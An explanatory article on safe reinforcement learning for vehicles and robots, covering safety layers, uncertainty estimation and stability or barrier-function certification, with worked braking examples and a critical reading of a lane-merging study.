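# Three approaches to safe reinforcement learning: post-optimisation safety layers, uncertainty estimation and stability certification

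## Reinforcement learning and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and nobody tells it which action is right. Researchers have used the method to play games, control robots, cool data centres and drive cars. A bad action in a car can kill someone, and engineers who want to use a learned controller there can make it safer in three broad ways. They can add a layer after learning that checks or changes its actions, have it avoid what it is unsure about, or prove that it behaves well. Each approach needs a definition of "safe" for a machine that acts step after step, and researchers use more than one.

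### A car and an obstacle

A car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to swerve. Its *state* is its distance to the obstacle and its speed. Every tenth of a second, the agent chooses an *action*, which is an acceleration, positive for throttle and negative for braking. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, say one point for every metre of progress. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, nowadays usually a neural network. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode. Later rewards normally count for less, with a reward *h* steps ahead multiplied by γ^h, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

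States, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities that one state follows another, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. Learning is then a search for the policy π with the highest expected return,

V_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce.

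That formula doesn't include the obstacle. An agent that earns points for progress will learn to drive fast. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), opens with the example of a self-driving car that can collect a high reward at high speed while its chance of hitting something goes up. The designer can subtract points for a crash, which helps, but the formula averages that penalty with all the other rewards.

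### Why a high average can hide a disaster

Suppose a run earns 100 points, or −1,000 if the agent crashes. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs then averages 99.89 points, while one that never crashes averages 100. The ordinary noise of training easily hides this difference.

Long testing is the obvious remedy, but Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε test episodes. Even then, a policy that fails at rate ε has about a 37% chance of getting through 1/ε episodes without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly 3/ε episodes. In their example, a car company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. It would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to learn whether the car is worth releasing.

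In simulation, Uesato and colleagues trained agents to keep a humanoid body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so an evaluator who tested it on 50,000 random starting positions would probably have seen no falls. They then trained a second network on the failures of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and used it to pick out difficult starting positions. This found a fall after about 33 episodes. In simulated driving, the same method cut the search for a collision from about 1,000 episodes to 5. The average failure rate was low because most situations were harmless, but a few were quite likely to end badly. The problem is worse on real roads. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes it to the combination of rare dangerous events and the many ways driving situations can differ, which leaves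 gaps even after millions of test miles.

Neural networks add another difficulty. Training adjusts a network to do well on the inputs it meets in training, but nothing guarantees sensible outputs on other inputs. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a simulated aircraft that steers along the runway by camera, where certain runway markings caused the controller to steer off the runway. Learned controllers in general have this weakness, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them.

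### Two meanings of "safe"

One way to bring safety into the problem keeps the averaging and adds a second average. Next to the reward, the designer defines a cost, for instance 1 for every step in which the car touches something and 0 otherwise. The task is then to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d,

where V_c(π) is the expected total cost, with the same form as the expected return, and d is a budget. This is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put its popularity down partly to that shared form: one can fold a weighted cost into the reward and carry on with much the same machinery as before.

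A limit on average cost makes sense for fuel or tyre wear, but it is odd for collisions. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. With d = 0.001, a policy that crashes once in every thousand runs therefore satisfies the constraint.

An average can hide more when costs add up over a run. With a budget of 25, for example, a policy might cost 10 in 95 of every 100 runs and 300 in the other five. Its average cost is 24.5, which is within budget, but the average over the worst ten runs is 155. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measure the mean cost of the worst 10% of runs and count a policy as tail-safe only if that figure is also within budget. They applied this test to five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks because mean cost, the figure usually reported, cannot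 reveal such runs. A limit on total cost also allows low costs at some steps to offset high costs at others within a single run. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) contrasts this with limits that apply separately at every step, which do not allow such offsetting.

The stricter meaning of "safe" does away with budgets. The designer marks out a *failure set* F, the states that the system must never reach, and requires that no run enter it at any step. For the car, F contains every state in which the distance to the obstacle is zero or less. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the requirement as

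Pr[s_t ∉ F for all t] = 1,

where s_t is the state at step t. They say outright that CMDPs can permit rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs. The two definitions meet only in a limiting case, when the budget is exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues make the same point with a robot that holds a glass: it may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, and no amount of earlier good handling makes up for letting go too soon.

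Satisfying constraints with a probability of exactly 1 is a demanding requirement that depends on assumptions about the environment. If a pedestrian may appear anywhere at any moment, no policy except standing still can meet it. The assumptions must specify the possible conditions, such as how strong the wind gets or how fast other cars move, and the guarantee holds only under those conditions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by ranking safety claims in three levels. The highest guarantees that every constraint is met at every step, the middle one guarantees that each constraint is met with a stated probability, and the lowest only encourages good behaviour. In this ranking, limits on expected total cost belong to the lowest level, and so does the whole CMDP approach, which relies on them.

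Either definition must also specify whether the policy has to be safe during training or only afterwards. A policy that is safe in use may have crashed hundreds of times while it was learning, because a reinforcement learning agent starts with more or less random actions and has to try unfamiliar ones to improve. Crashes in a simulator waste only computing time, but crashes on a real robot can damage hardware or injure people. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes *safe deployment*, which concerns only the finished policy, from *safe exploration*, which covers every policy along the way. Safe exploration is harder to achieve. According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that stay safe throughout training either need a lot of prior knowledge about the environment or must explore gradually from a policy already known to be safe, and both kinds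 are more cautious than methods that only need to be safe by the end of training.

### Forty metres: the safe set

It might seem enough to ask, before each action, whether the next state is a crash. The car shows why it is not. Say it travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs four seconds to stop, at an average of 10 m/s, and so covers

20² / (2 · 5) = 40 m.

At 39 m from the obstacle, the car has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. Even if it brakes fully from that point, it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 · 5 · 39), or about 3 m/s.

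A check that looks only at the next step does not detect this. The car covers 2 m in each tenth of a second, so an action taken at 39 m leads to 37 m, where the car has not crashed, and the action passes. The actions at 37 m, 35 m and so on down to 3 m also pass. The first action to fail is at 1 m, and braking from there slows the car only from 20 m/s to about 19.7 m/s before the impact.

The check should test whether a state is in the *safe set*, the set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever. Control engineers call such a set controlled-invariant, because from every state in it at least one available action keeps the system inside. For the car, a state with distance D and speed v belongs to the safe set when D ≥ v²/(2 · 5), which allows up to 20 m/s at 40 m but only 10 m/s at 10 m. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues,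 2021) derives the same boundary for a vehicle approaching a wall. It uses the term "inevitable collision states" for the states outside the boundary, where the crash has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided.

Looking one step ahead is now enough, provided the check compares the next state with the safe set rather than the failure set. At 43 m the car may hold its speed, since that takes it to 41 m. Holding its speed again would take it to 39 m, which is outside the safe set, so it brakes at 41 m and stops with a metre to spare. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) applies this kind of test, allowing an action only if the state it leads to is still recoverable.

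The 40 m figure depends on the assumptions behind it. A wet road that halves the braking makes it 80 m. Half a second of delay before the brakes take effect adds another 10 m, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists lead time for sensing and switching as a condition for handing over control safely. The example also excluded swerving. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares full braking with evasive manoeuvres in a simple simulated system and finds that each works from some states where the others fail, so a safe set based on braking alone can be smaller than the true one.

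### Backup controllers and planning ahead

For a car on a straight line, a single inequality defines the safe set. For machines with many moving parts, Hobbs and colleagues warn, the methods for computing such sets become intractable or give sets that are much too small. Engineers often use a *backup controller* instead, a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one cannot be trusted. For the car, it can simply apply full braking. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) states that such a controller must bring the system to a set of states known to be safe within a fixed time, without breaking any constraint on the way. A computer can then check whether a state is safe by simulating the backup manoeuvre from it, without computing the whole safe set.

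Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was the pilot, but the arrangement works the same way whatever controller it overrides.

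*Model predictive control* (MPC) is a planning method used in many safety schemes. As Brunke and colleagues describe it, the controller uses a model of the system at every step to find the best sequence of actions over a limited period, subject to the constraints, then carries out only the first action and plans again from the new state. The braking problem returns because the plan covers only a limited period. Starting 42 m from the obstacle, a two-second plan can hold 20 m/s throughout and end 2 m short of it. Designers therefore commonly require the plan to end in a set of states from which a known controller can safely take over.

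### Safety is not stability

Control engineers have long cared about stability, which is easy to confuse with safety. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*. A policy is safe if the system never enters an unsafe region, and stable if the system stays near a target point or, in the stronger form, returns to it.

Suppose the car should stop 5 m short of the obstacle. A policy that rolls it back and forth forever between 60 m and 100 m from the obstacle is safe, but the car never reaches its stopping point. A policy can also meet the mathematical definition of stability and still hit the obstacle, if the car overshoots its stopping point by 6 m before settling back on it.

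A proof of stability can serve as a proof of safety. If every run that starts in some region stays there as it converges to the target, and the region contains no failure state, then no run from that region can fail. Hobbs and colleagues list this as a common way of finding a safe set, usually with the help of a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory. Jin and colleagues object that requiring stability is too strict, since a safe policy need not settle anywhere. For example, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle at a safe height without ever coming to rest.

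## The three-way classification and what it sorts

The division into added layers, uncertainty and proof comes from *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021), a broader review of how a car or an aircraft that contains machine learning could obtain safety certification. Certification there means written assurance from an outside party that a product meets specified requirements. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and DO-178C covers airborne software, but both standards deal with programs whose rules people wrote. A trained network learns its rules from data, and at the time of the review no certification method existed for such software.

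Tambon and colleagues therefore gathered research that might help create one. They sorted it into six categories: robustness to unusual inputs, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning, and proposals for a whole certification process. The three classes subdivide the safe reinforcement learning category.

### Why so many of the examples are cars

The reviewers searched seven databases for papers published between January 2015 and September 2020. They combined machine learning terms such as "neural network" and "reinforcement learning" with "safety critical", "safety assurance" and "certification". On its own, "certification" returned papers about educational certificates, as well as many about medicine or transport. The reviewers wanted the transport papers, so they narrowed "certification" with words such as "automotive", "pilot" and "avionic".

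The searches returned 13,464 results, from which the reviewers selected 249 papers to read in full. They then dropped 36 and added four that the remaining papers cited repeatedly, for a total of 217.

Tambon and colleagues also excluded methods that could not apply to transport, and they scored general-purpose methods partly on whether someone had tested them on a transport system. A method could still pass without such a test, because a full score for generality and a zero for transport averaged out to the pass mark. This is why the review includes a chemical reactor example. The many driving examples therefore result largely from the reviewers' question, and are not evidence that reinforcement learning is safer or more common in cars than elsewhere.

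The sample is also small. The review lists 24 papers on safe reinforcement learning, while Brunke and colleagues, writing in the same year, put the literature at over a thousand publications.

### Twenty-four papers in three classes

Each of the 24 papers falls into only one of the three classes. Four come under post-optimisation, four under uncertainty estimation and sixteen under certification.

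Tambon and colleagues define **post-optimisation** as adding a safety layer after the reinforcement learning to exclude unsafe actions. Hart, Rychly and Knoll (2019) re-optimise the lane-merging manoeuvre that a policy proposes for a car, then check the result for collisions (see the lane-merging section below). Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) combine hand-written rules with a network that predicts whether a simulated car on a motorway is heading for an accident. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2018) use predictions of other traffic to get a car through an intersection without colliding or forcing others to brake hard. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2020) adjust a robot's speed among moving obstacles. They separate harmless mistakes from harmful ones and add a safety function that prevents nearly all of the harmful ones, assuming the designer knows how often each operating condition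 will occur.

The name "post-optimisation" fits the lane-merging planner best, because that planner runs a second optimisation on the policy's output. The class covers any safety layer placed after a learned policy, whether or not the layer optimises anything.

**Uncertainty estimation** means estimating what the agent does not know, so that it can avoid some actions and cope better with observations it has not seen before. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) train a group of networks to predict collisions with pedestrians, and the robot keeps its distance when the predictions are uncertain (described below). Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) train a model in settings where failure does little harm, then use its estimates of danger to adapt cautiously to a setting where failure does serious harm. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) learn the whole distribution of future reward, so that a simulated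 car can choose actions based on how bad the outcome might be. The fourth paper is the failure search by Uesato and colleagues, described in the previous section.

Two of these four fit the definition only loosely. "What the agent does not know" suggests model uncertainty, which comes from too little data and shrinks as more arrives. A distribution of future reward also contains outcome uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data the agent has. For example, even with data from a million earlier merges, a car cannot be sure whether the driver in the next lane will let it in. The method of Uesato and colleagues estimates how likely an agent is to fail from a given start, which helps an evaluator find failures but does not change how the agent acts.

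The third heading, **certification of RL-based controllers**, covers anything that provides theoretical guarantees for them. Going by the review's summaries, only two of the sixteen papers have stability as their main result. Nguyen, Matschek and colleagues (2020) give conditions under which a special type of neural network keeps a system stable, and test them on a stirred chemical tank. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) prove stability with a model learned from data, and use further data to enlarge the region in which the proof holds. The section on proofs of stability covers both papers.

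Five papers rely on safe sets or on model predictive control. Chakrabarty, Quirynen and colleagues (2019) compute a safe set along with each new policy, so that the states and control inputs always stay within the design limits. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) project any unsafe action onto a safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger wrote two papers on planning with a model whose parameters are uncertain. One of these papers tightens the constraints to limit the expected number of unsafe learning episodes. They also worked with Hewing and Carron on the paper about probabilistic predictive certification, which is discussed in "A method that belongs to all three classes".

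Two more papers present methods that search for policies under a budget, as in the constrained Markov decision processes of the previous section. Wen and Topcu (2020) limit the expected cost of a run, and Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) learn a policy entirely from data that other policies collected.

Another three papers borrow methods from software verification. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2020) write the task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid the crater and eventually reach the target", and guide the learning to satisfy them. One of their benchmarks involves a Mars rover. Bacci and Parker (2020) use model checking, which analyses a mathematical model of the agent's behaviour to compute the probability that the agent reaches a failure state from a given start. Fulton and Platzer (2019) maintain several models of the environment and discard those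 that observations contradict, while preserving the safety constraint.

The last four come under barrier functions. A barrier function is a function whose value grows without limit as the system nears the edge of its safe set, so a controller that keeps the value finite never crosses the edge. For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², one such function is 1/(D − v²/10), where D is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. At 20 m/s its value is 0.1 when the obstacle is 50 m away, 1 at 41 m and 10 at 40.1 m. Marvi and Kiumarsi (2020) add such a term to what the agent optimises and test the result on lane changes. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) combine a reinforcement learning controller with one based on barrier functions and apply the pair to following another car. Yang, Vamvoudakis and Modares (2020) extend the idea to systems with several players. Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues (2019)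 alternate training with an automatic search for counterexamples, and penalise the network for each one until the search proves that none is left.

Each of these sixteen results is a proven mathematical statement about a controller, usually in a model of its surroundings. None is a certificate in the sense the review starts from, where an authority certifies a product, as in aviation. A regulator might one day accept such a statement as part of the evidence for certification.

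### Why one method can belong to several classes

The three headings describe different aspects of a safeguard, so a single method can fall under all three. "Post-optimisation" refers to where the safeguard acts, which is between the policy and the environment. "Uncertainty estimation" refers to the information it uses, and "certification" to what someone has proved about it.

In the car example, suppose the engineer no longer knows exactly how hard the car can brake, but a few trials suggest at least 4.5 m/s². She adds a filter that passes the policy's action if the next state satisfies D ≥ v²/(2 · 4.5), and otherwise applies full braking. At 20 m/s, the filter keeps the car at least 44.4 m from the obstacle, compared with 40 m under the earlier figure of 5 m/s².

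This filter is post-optimisation because it acts after the policy. It also belongs under uncertainty estimation, because the extra 4.4 m covers what the engineer does not know. If more trials raised her lower limit to 4.9 m/s², the stopping distance would shrink to 40.8 m. The filter also comes with a proof that full braking always stops the car in time, as long as the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² and the car starts inside the set. If she is only 95% confident that the brakes will deliver 4.5 m/s², she can be no more confident than that in the guarantee.

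Each property can also occur without the others. Baheri and colleagues use an accident predictor as a layer but offer no proof. Le and colleagues prove that a policy respects its constraints, but their method does not intercept its actions afterwards. Tang and colleagues build caution into the policy itself, with neither a separate layer nor a guarantee.

Several of the papers under certification could fit equally well in another category. Gros and colleagues use a projection that changes unsafe actions into safe ones, as a safety layer does. Berkenkamp and colleagues base their proof on an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The boundaries of the safe reinforcement learning category itself are just as loose. Tambon and colleagues put a neural network that learns Lyapunov functions under robustness, a general safety framework for learned robot controllers under uncertainty, and "safety cages"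 for self-driving software under a miscellaneous heading. They put a monitoring system with a backup, for an aircraft that taxis by neural network, under proposals for a whole certification process, although it is also a safeguard around a learned component.

The reviewers acknowledge that some papers fitted several categories. They either listed such papers more than once or classified them by their main contribution, so the counts of four, four and sixteen depend a good deal on these decisions. The counts still show that a theoretical guarantee was the most common reason for a paper on safe reinforcement learning to pass this particular search.

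### The reviewers' own warnings

Tambon and colleagues are not enthusiastic about any of the three classes. They find the stability results interesting but their scope impractical, because most certification had covered toy problems or simple control tasks. The examples of a single chemical tank, a simulated car on a narrow road and a generic search task for a drone support this view. The judgement covers work up to September 2020, and how far it still holds depends on later cases.

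They worry that a method for estimating uncertainty may predict failures well in one situation and badly in another, so they recommend testing each method in a variety of dangerous scenarios. This helps, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent has never seen, which is part of the difficulty that uncertainty estimates were supposed to relieve.

They also find it unrealistic, in many real problems, to assume that a set of safe states is known beforehand. Barrier functions need such a set to guarantee anything, and nobody can simply write one down for a car driving among pedestrians and cyclists. The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues partly addresses this problem by enlarging its safe region as data comes in, but according to Brunke and colleagues it still needs an initial safe policy.

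The reviewers' harshest warning is that using one machine learning system to make another safe is not safe unless someone has checked the safeguard's outputs. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 situations, and a learned guard misses one dangerous choice in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 situations. But both may have been trained on similar data and may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs. In the worst case, the guard misses every dangerous choice the policy makes, and a dangerous action gets through once in 1,000 situations.

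Taken strictly, this warning counts against all four papers in the uncertainty class, since each relies on a learned estimate, and against the accident predictor under post-optimisation. It does not rule out a learned component with a known bound on its errors. Elsewhere in the review, Tambon and colleagues discuss designs in which only a monitor and its recovery mechanism need certification, as long as the monitor is easier to certify than the network it watches. A braking rule easily meets that condition, but a second neural network of similar size probably does not.

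### Other ways to divide the field

The best-known earlier classification comes from García and Fernández (2015). In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they wrote that the field had no established taxonomy and proposed classifying methods by which part of the learning process they change. Some methods change the *optimisation criterion*, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. Others keep the criterion and change the *exploration process*, how the agent tries out actions.

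The first branch includes policies that maximise the worst possible return, policies that weigh return against risk, and policies that keep a cost within bounds. García and Fernández illustrate the worst-case criterion with an example from Heger (1994). One policy earns one point more than another on average, but its worst run earns 266 points less. An agent that maximises the worst case therefore picks the second policy, despite its slightly lower average. The worst-case criterion also has a drawback, as Heger's learning method proved extremely pessimistic in a later test on a simulated cliff edge.

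In the second branch, the agent gets outside help or uses a measure of risk to choose what to try. The help may be examples to start from, demonstrations to derive a policy from, or a teacher's advice during learning. The teacher can be a person or a simple controller and need not be an expert in the task.

The two branches of this scheme also overlap. García and Fernández note that changing the criterion also changes how the agent explores, so their second branch strictly contains the first. For comparison with the three classes, it matters more that both branches describe changes to learning. Wen and Topcu's budgeted policy search fits easily under the first. The lane-merging planner has no obvious place in either, because its safeguard operates after the policy has finished learning.

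Brunke and colleagues also use three categories, but sort by how much the designer knows in advance and how strong the resulting guarantee is. In the first category, the designer has a model of the robot, learns the uncertain parts from data and gets guarantees from control theory. The second covers reinforcement learning that usually starts without a model and only encourages safe behaviour. The third covers methods for certifying learned controllers that do not account for safety constraints themselves. The first and third typically reach the upper two of their three safety levels, and the second stays at the lowest.

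Readers who come from the earlier review may misread the word "certifying" in Brunke and colleagues' third category. Brunke and colleagues use it for methods that restrict the policy, switch to a backup controller or modify the action directly, and much of this would be post-optimisation under Tambon and colleagues' definition. They put Berkenkamp and colleagues' stability method, which the review classes as certification, in the first category because it starts from a partly known model. They put Zhang and colleagues' cautious adaptation method in the second because it offers no guarantee. The second category also includes a layer that moves each action to the nearest safe one using learned linear constraints (see "Correcting each action before it is executed"). Brunke and colleagues note that this layer closely resembles the filters in their third category, but they give more weight to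 the strength of the guarantee than to where the safeguard acts.

Two surveys each concentrate on one family of methods. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) deals mainly with policies that keep expected costs within a budget, which it describes as the prevalent formalism of recent years, and treats single agents and groups of agents separately. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) starts from mathematical certificates. Both subjects would fit in the third class of Tambon and colleagues, where expected-cost budgets account for two papers out of sixteen. The search terms probably explain why the prevalent formalism is so rare there, since a paper on budgeted learning seldom needs to mention pilots, avionics or certification.

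## Re-optimising a learned manoeuvre: lane merging

A car on a slip road has to join a lane where other cars are driving. In *Lane-Merging Using Policy-based Reinforcement Learning and Post-Optimization* (Hart, Rychly and Knoll, 2020), a learned policy proposes a trajectory for the merge, and a conventional optimiser then reworks the whole trajectory. The safety layer in the next section instead corrects one action at a time.

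The optimiser minimises a cost function written by engineers, using an explicit model of the car, so unlike the policy it does not depend on training on similar traffic. However, it becomes too slow when the traffic allows many different manoeuvres.

### In front or behind

Suppose the merging car and a red car are due to reach the end of the slip road at the same moment. The merging car can speed up and merge in front of the red car, or slow down and merge behind it. Merging in front slightly earlier or faster is still merging in front, but gradually changing either manoeuvre into the other means passing through a plan in which the cars collide.

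A *homotopy class* is a group of trajectories that share a start and an end and that gradual changes can turn into one another, with no version along the way touching an obstacle. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives the formal definition and extends the idea to trajectories with different ends, because a car that merges in front of another ends up further along the road than one that merges behind.

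These classes matter because the optimiser starts from one plan and lowers its cost in small steps. Suppose the best plan for merging behind the red car has a cost of 10, the best plan for merging in front has a cost of 6, and every plan in between involves a crash and has a cost in the hundreds. An optimiser that starts from a plan to merge behind will reach 10 and stop. To be sure of finding the plan with a cost of 6, an engineer has to run the optimiser once for each class. Five cars in a row leave six places to merge, so the engineer needs six runs.

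In the method of Hart and colleagues, the policy chooses whether to merge in front or behind, and the optimiser runs once, starting from the policy's manoeuvre. They call the result globally optimal, but that depends on their assumption that the policy's plan is already close to the best one. If the policy merges behind when merging in front would be better, the optimiser returns a smoother version of the worse manoeuvre. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes an alternative that avoids this risk but needs more computation. A guidance planner finds trajectories in several classes, and separate optimisers improve them in parallel, with extra constraints that keep each trajectory in its class.

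### From the policy's plan to the final one

Hart and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. The network receives the position and velocity of every car and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. At each step, the agent earns up to 10 points for driving at the desired speed and up to 10 for staying near its reference path. It loses points for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and 100 points for a collision. The collision penalty therefore cancels out the reward from five perfect steps, and if the crash ends the run, the agent also loses whatever it would have earned afterwards.

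To plan a merge, the program first runs the trained policy forward in a simulator, always taking the policy's most likely action. The other cars either hold their speed or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts each car's speed to the traffic ahead. The program stores every car's path.

The optimiser then adjusts the steering and acceleration to minimise

J = J_jerk + J_col + (distance from the policy's trajectory).

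J_jerk penalises squared jerk. J_col applies once the car comes within a set safety distance of another car or the road edge. A model of the car's motion converts the controls into a path, so the optimiser considers only paths that are feasible under this model. The finished trajectory is then checked separately for collisions.

Hart and colleagues say that this accounts for interaction between drivers, because the stored paths include the other cars' reactions. But the other cars were reacting to the policy's trajectory, and their paths stay fixed when the optimiser changes it. Suppose the policy merges early and the driver behind brakes to make room. If the optimiser then delays the merge by half a second, the stored path still has that driver braking at the original time, before the merging car arrives. The third term in J limits this error by keeping the new trajectory close to the old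 one.

### Speed and success rates

One pass through the policy network took about 2.24 ms on a laptop processor, so a plan of 50 steps takes about 112 ms. Hart and colleagues quote about 206 ms for optimising one homotopy class over 40 steps, a figure from an earlier paper by two of them. The policy needs about 90 ms for the same 40 steps, so the policy and one optimisation together take roughly 296 ms. Optimising two classes one after the other would take 412 ms, and six would take over 1.2 seconds. The policy therefore saves little time with a single red car but a lot in heavy traffic. These figures leave out the time for simulating the other cars, and running the optimisations in parallel would reduce the policy's advantage.

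Hart and colleagues tested the policy on its own in three simulated scenarios. It finished without causing a collision in 99.99% of runs on a two-lane road with two other cars, 97.31% with three other cars, and 96.05% on a highway with five. All the cars started at 4 to 6 m/s and aimed for 5 m/s (18 km/h), even on the highway.

Hart and colleagues state that they ran the scenarios 1,000 times, but none of the three percentages can result from 1,000 runs. A single failure in 1,000 runs gives a success rate of 99.9%, and a rate of 99.99% requires at least 10,000 runs. The figures may be averages over several evaluations, though the paper includes no explanation.

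The average rewards do not reflect these failures. The policy earned slightly more on average with three other cars than with two (1,827 points against 1,817), although its failure rate was about 270 times as high. However, the rewards are not strictly comparable because the starting positions differ between the scenarios.

### The claim of zero collisions

Hart and colleagues applied the full method to the two harder scenarios and write that the collision rate dropped to zero over the planning horizon. The policy alone had failed about 27 and 40 times per 1,000 runs, so this would be a substantial improvement. But their results table for the full method gives only jerk, and they report neither the number of runs nor a count of collisions. Even if they saw no collisions in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or about one merge in 330, by the rule of thumb for testing from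 the first section.

The jerk figures are also ambiguous, although the ride became much smoother on either reading. A column headed with a percent sign lists the optimised jerk relative to the policy's as 0.026 and 0.034. If these are ratios, about 3% of the jerk remained, but if they are percentages, jerk fell by a factor of about 3,000 or more.

Smoothing a learned driving plan does not necessarily make it safer. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser that keeps the plan's end point and smooths the path towards it, without considering other cars. In 185 scenes in one simulator, it raised one planner's comfort score from 14 to 97, but its collision-avoidance score rose only from 52 to 54. For three of the five planners tested in that simulator, the collision-avoidance score fell.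 In a second simulator, the share of runs with an at-fault collision fell by three to four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that the car's controller can follow smoother plans more easily, which may explain some of that reduction.

The planning horizon also limits the claim. As with the two-second plan in the first section, a collision can be unavoidable by the time the plan ends, and Hart and colleagues describe no condition on where a plan must end. They suggest that the car could brake hard if the optimiser finds no solution, but they report no test of this. A car that brakes halfway into a lane may be hit from behind.

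Finally, the test was easier than real traffic would be, because the forecast of the other cars came from the same kind of driver models that control them in the simulation. On a real road, the forecast would have to predict human drivers, whose rules are unknown. Hart and colleagues leave uncertainty, hidden vehicles and more sophisticated driver behaviour to future work.

### A penalty is not a limit

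The optimiser weighs the penalty for a collision against other penalties. Hart and colleagues describe their solver, from the open-source library Ceres Solver, as unconstrained. The library also accepts bounds, which would suit a maximum steering angle, but a minimum gap between two moving cars is a more complicated condition.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose the policy's trajectory passes 1 m from another car, and the designer wants at least 2 m. If *d* is the gap in the final plan, the optimiser might minimise

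(d − 1)² + w(2 − d)².

The first term keeps the plan near the policy's. The second penalises gaps *d* below 2 m, with weight *w*. Their sum is smallest at d = (1 + 2w)/(1 + w), which is 1.5 m for w = 1, 1.9 m for w = 9 and 1.99 m for w = 99. The gap stays below 2 m however large the weight is. A hard constraint, d ≥ 2, would give exactly 2 m.

A shortfall of a few centimetres is harmless if the safety distance is large. But suppose the policy's trajectory overlaps the other car by 1 m, a gap of −1 m. With w = 1, the optimiser leaves 0.5 m between the cars, but with w = 0.25 the cars still overlap by 0.4 m in its best plan.

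A solver with a hard constraint either finds a plan that keeps the distance or finds none, in which case the car can use a backup. With penalties alone, the solver can return a colliding plan as its best answer. Safety in this method therefore depends on the final collision check, and Hart and colleagues do not say how often a plan failed it or what the car did after a failure.

### A test that can reject a plan

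Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, combine a penalty with a separate test and measure the effect of each. They start with a three-second plan from VAD, a planner trained on recorded driving rather than by reinforcement learning. Their optimiser tries eight starting manoeuvres, including braking, accelerating and swerving, so the homotopy class does not depend on the learned plan alone. The objective rewards progress along the route and penalises closeness to other road users.

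The program then draws a box around every vehicle and pedestrian at each future moment, and rejects any plan that brings the car's own box within 5 cm of another. The car follows the best-scoring plan that passes. If no plan passes, it follows the centre line of its route at its current speed. A forward radar also caps the speed using a stopping-distance rule like the one in the first section, with 0.4 seconds added for reaction. With an obstacle 30 m ahead, the cap is about 13.5 m/s.

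On 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, this reduced collisions from 117 to 97, although average route completion rose from 56% to 72%. Collisions per kilometre fell by 31%.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method on 36 of the routes with one part removed at a time. The full version had 10 collisions. Without the box test but with the penalty, the car had 17 over almost the same distance. Without the reward for progress, it had only 2 but completed 15 routes instead of 22. Hu and colleagues warn that a stalled car may never reach the dangerous part of a route. The counts are small, but they support the concern about relying on a penalty alone.

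A plan can pass the box test and still end in a crash, because the boxes follow forecasts, which can be wrong, and the test considers only the most probable movement of each road user. When Hu and colleagues required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of situations with no acceptable plan rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. The method is also currently too slow for a real car. VAD takes about 132 ms per step and the refinement another 100 ms, while a controller that acts 20 times a second has only 50 ms per step.

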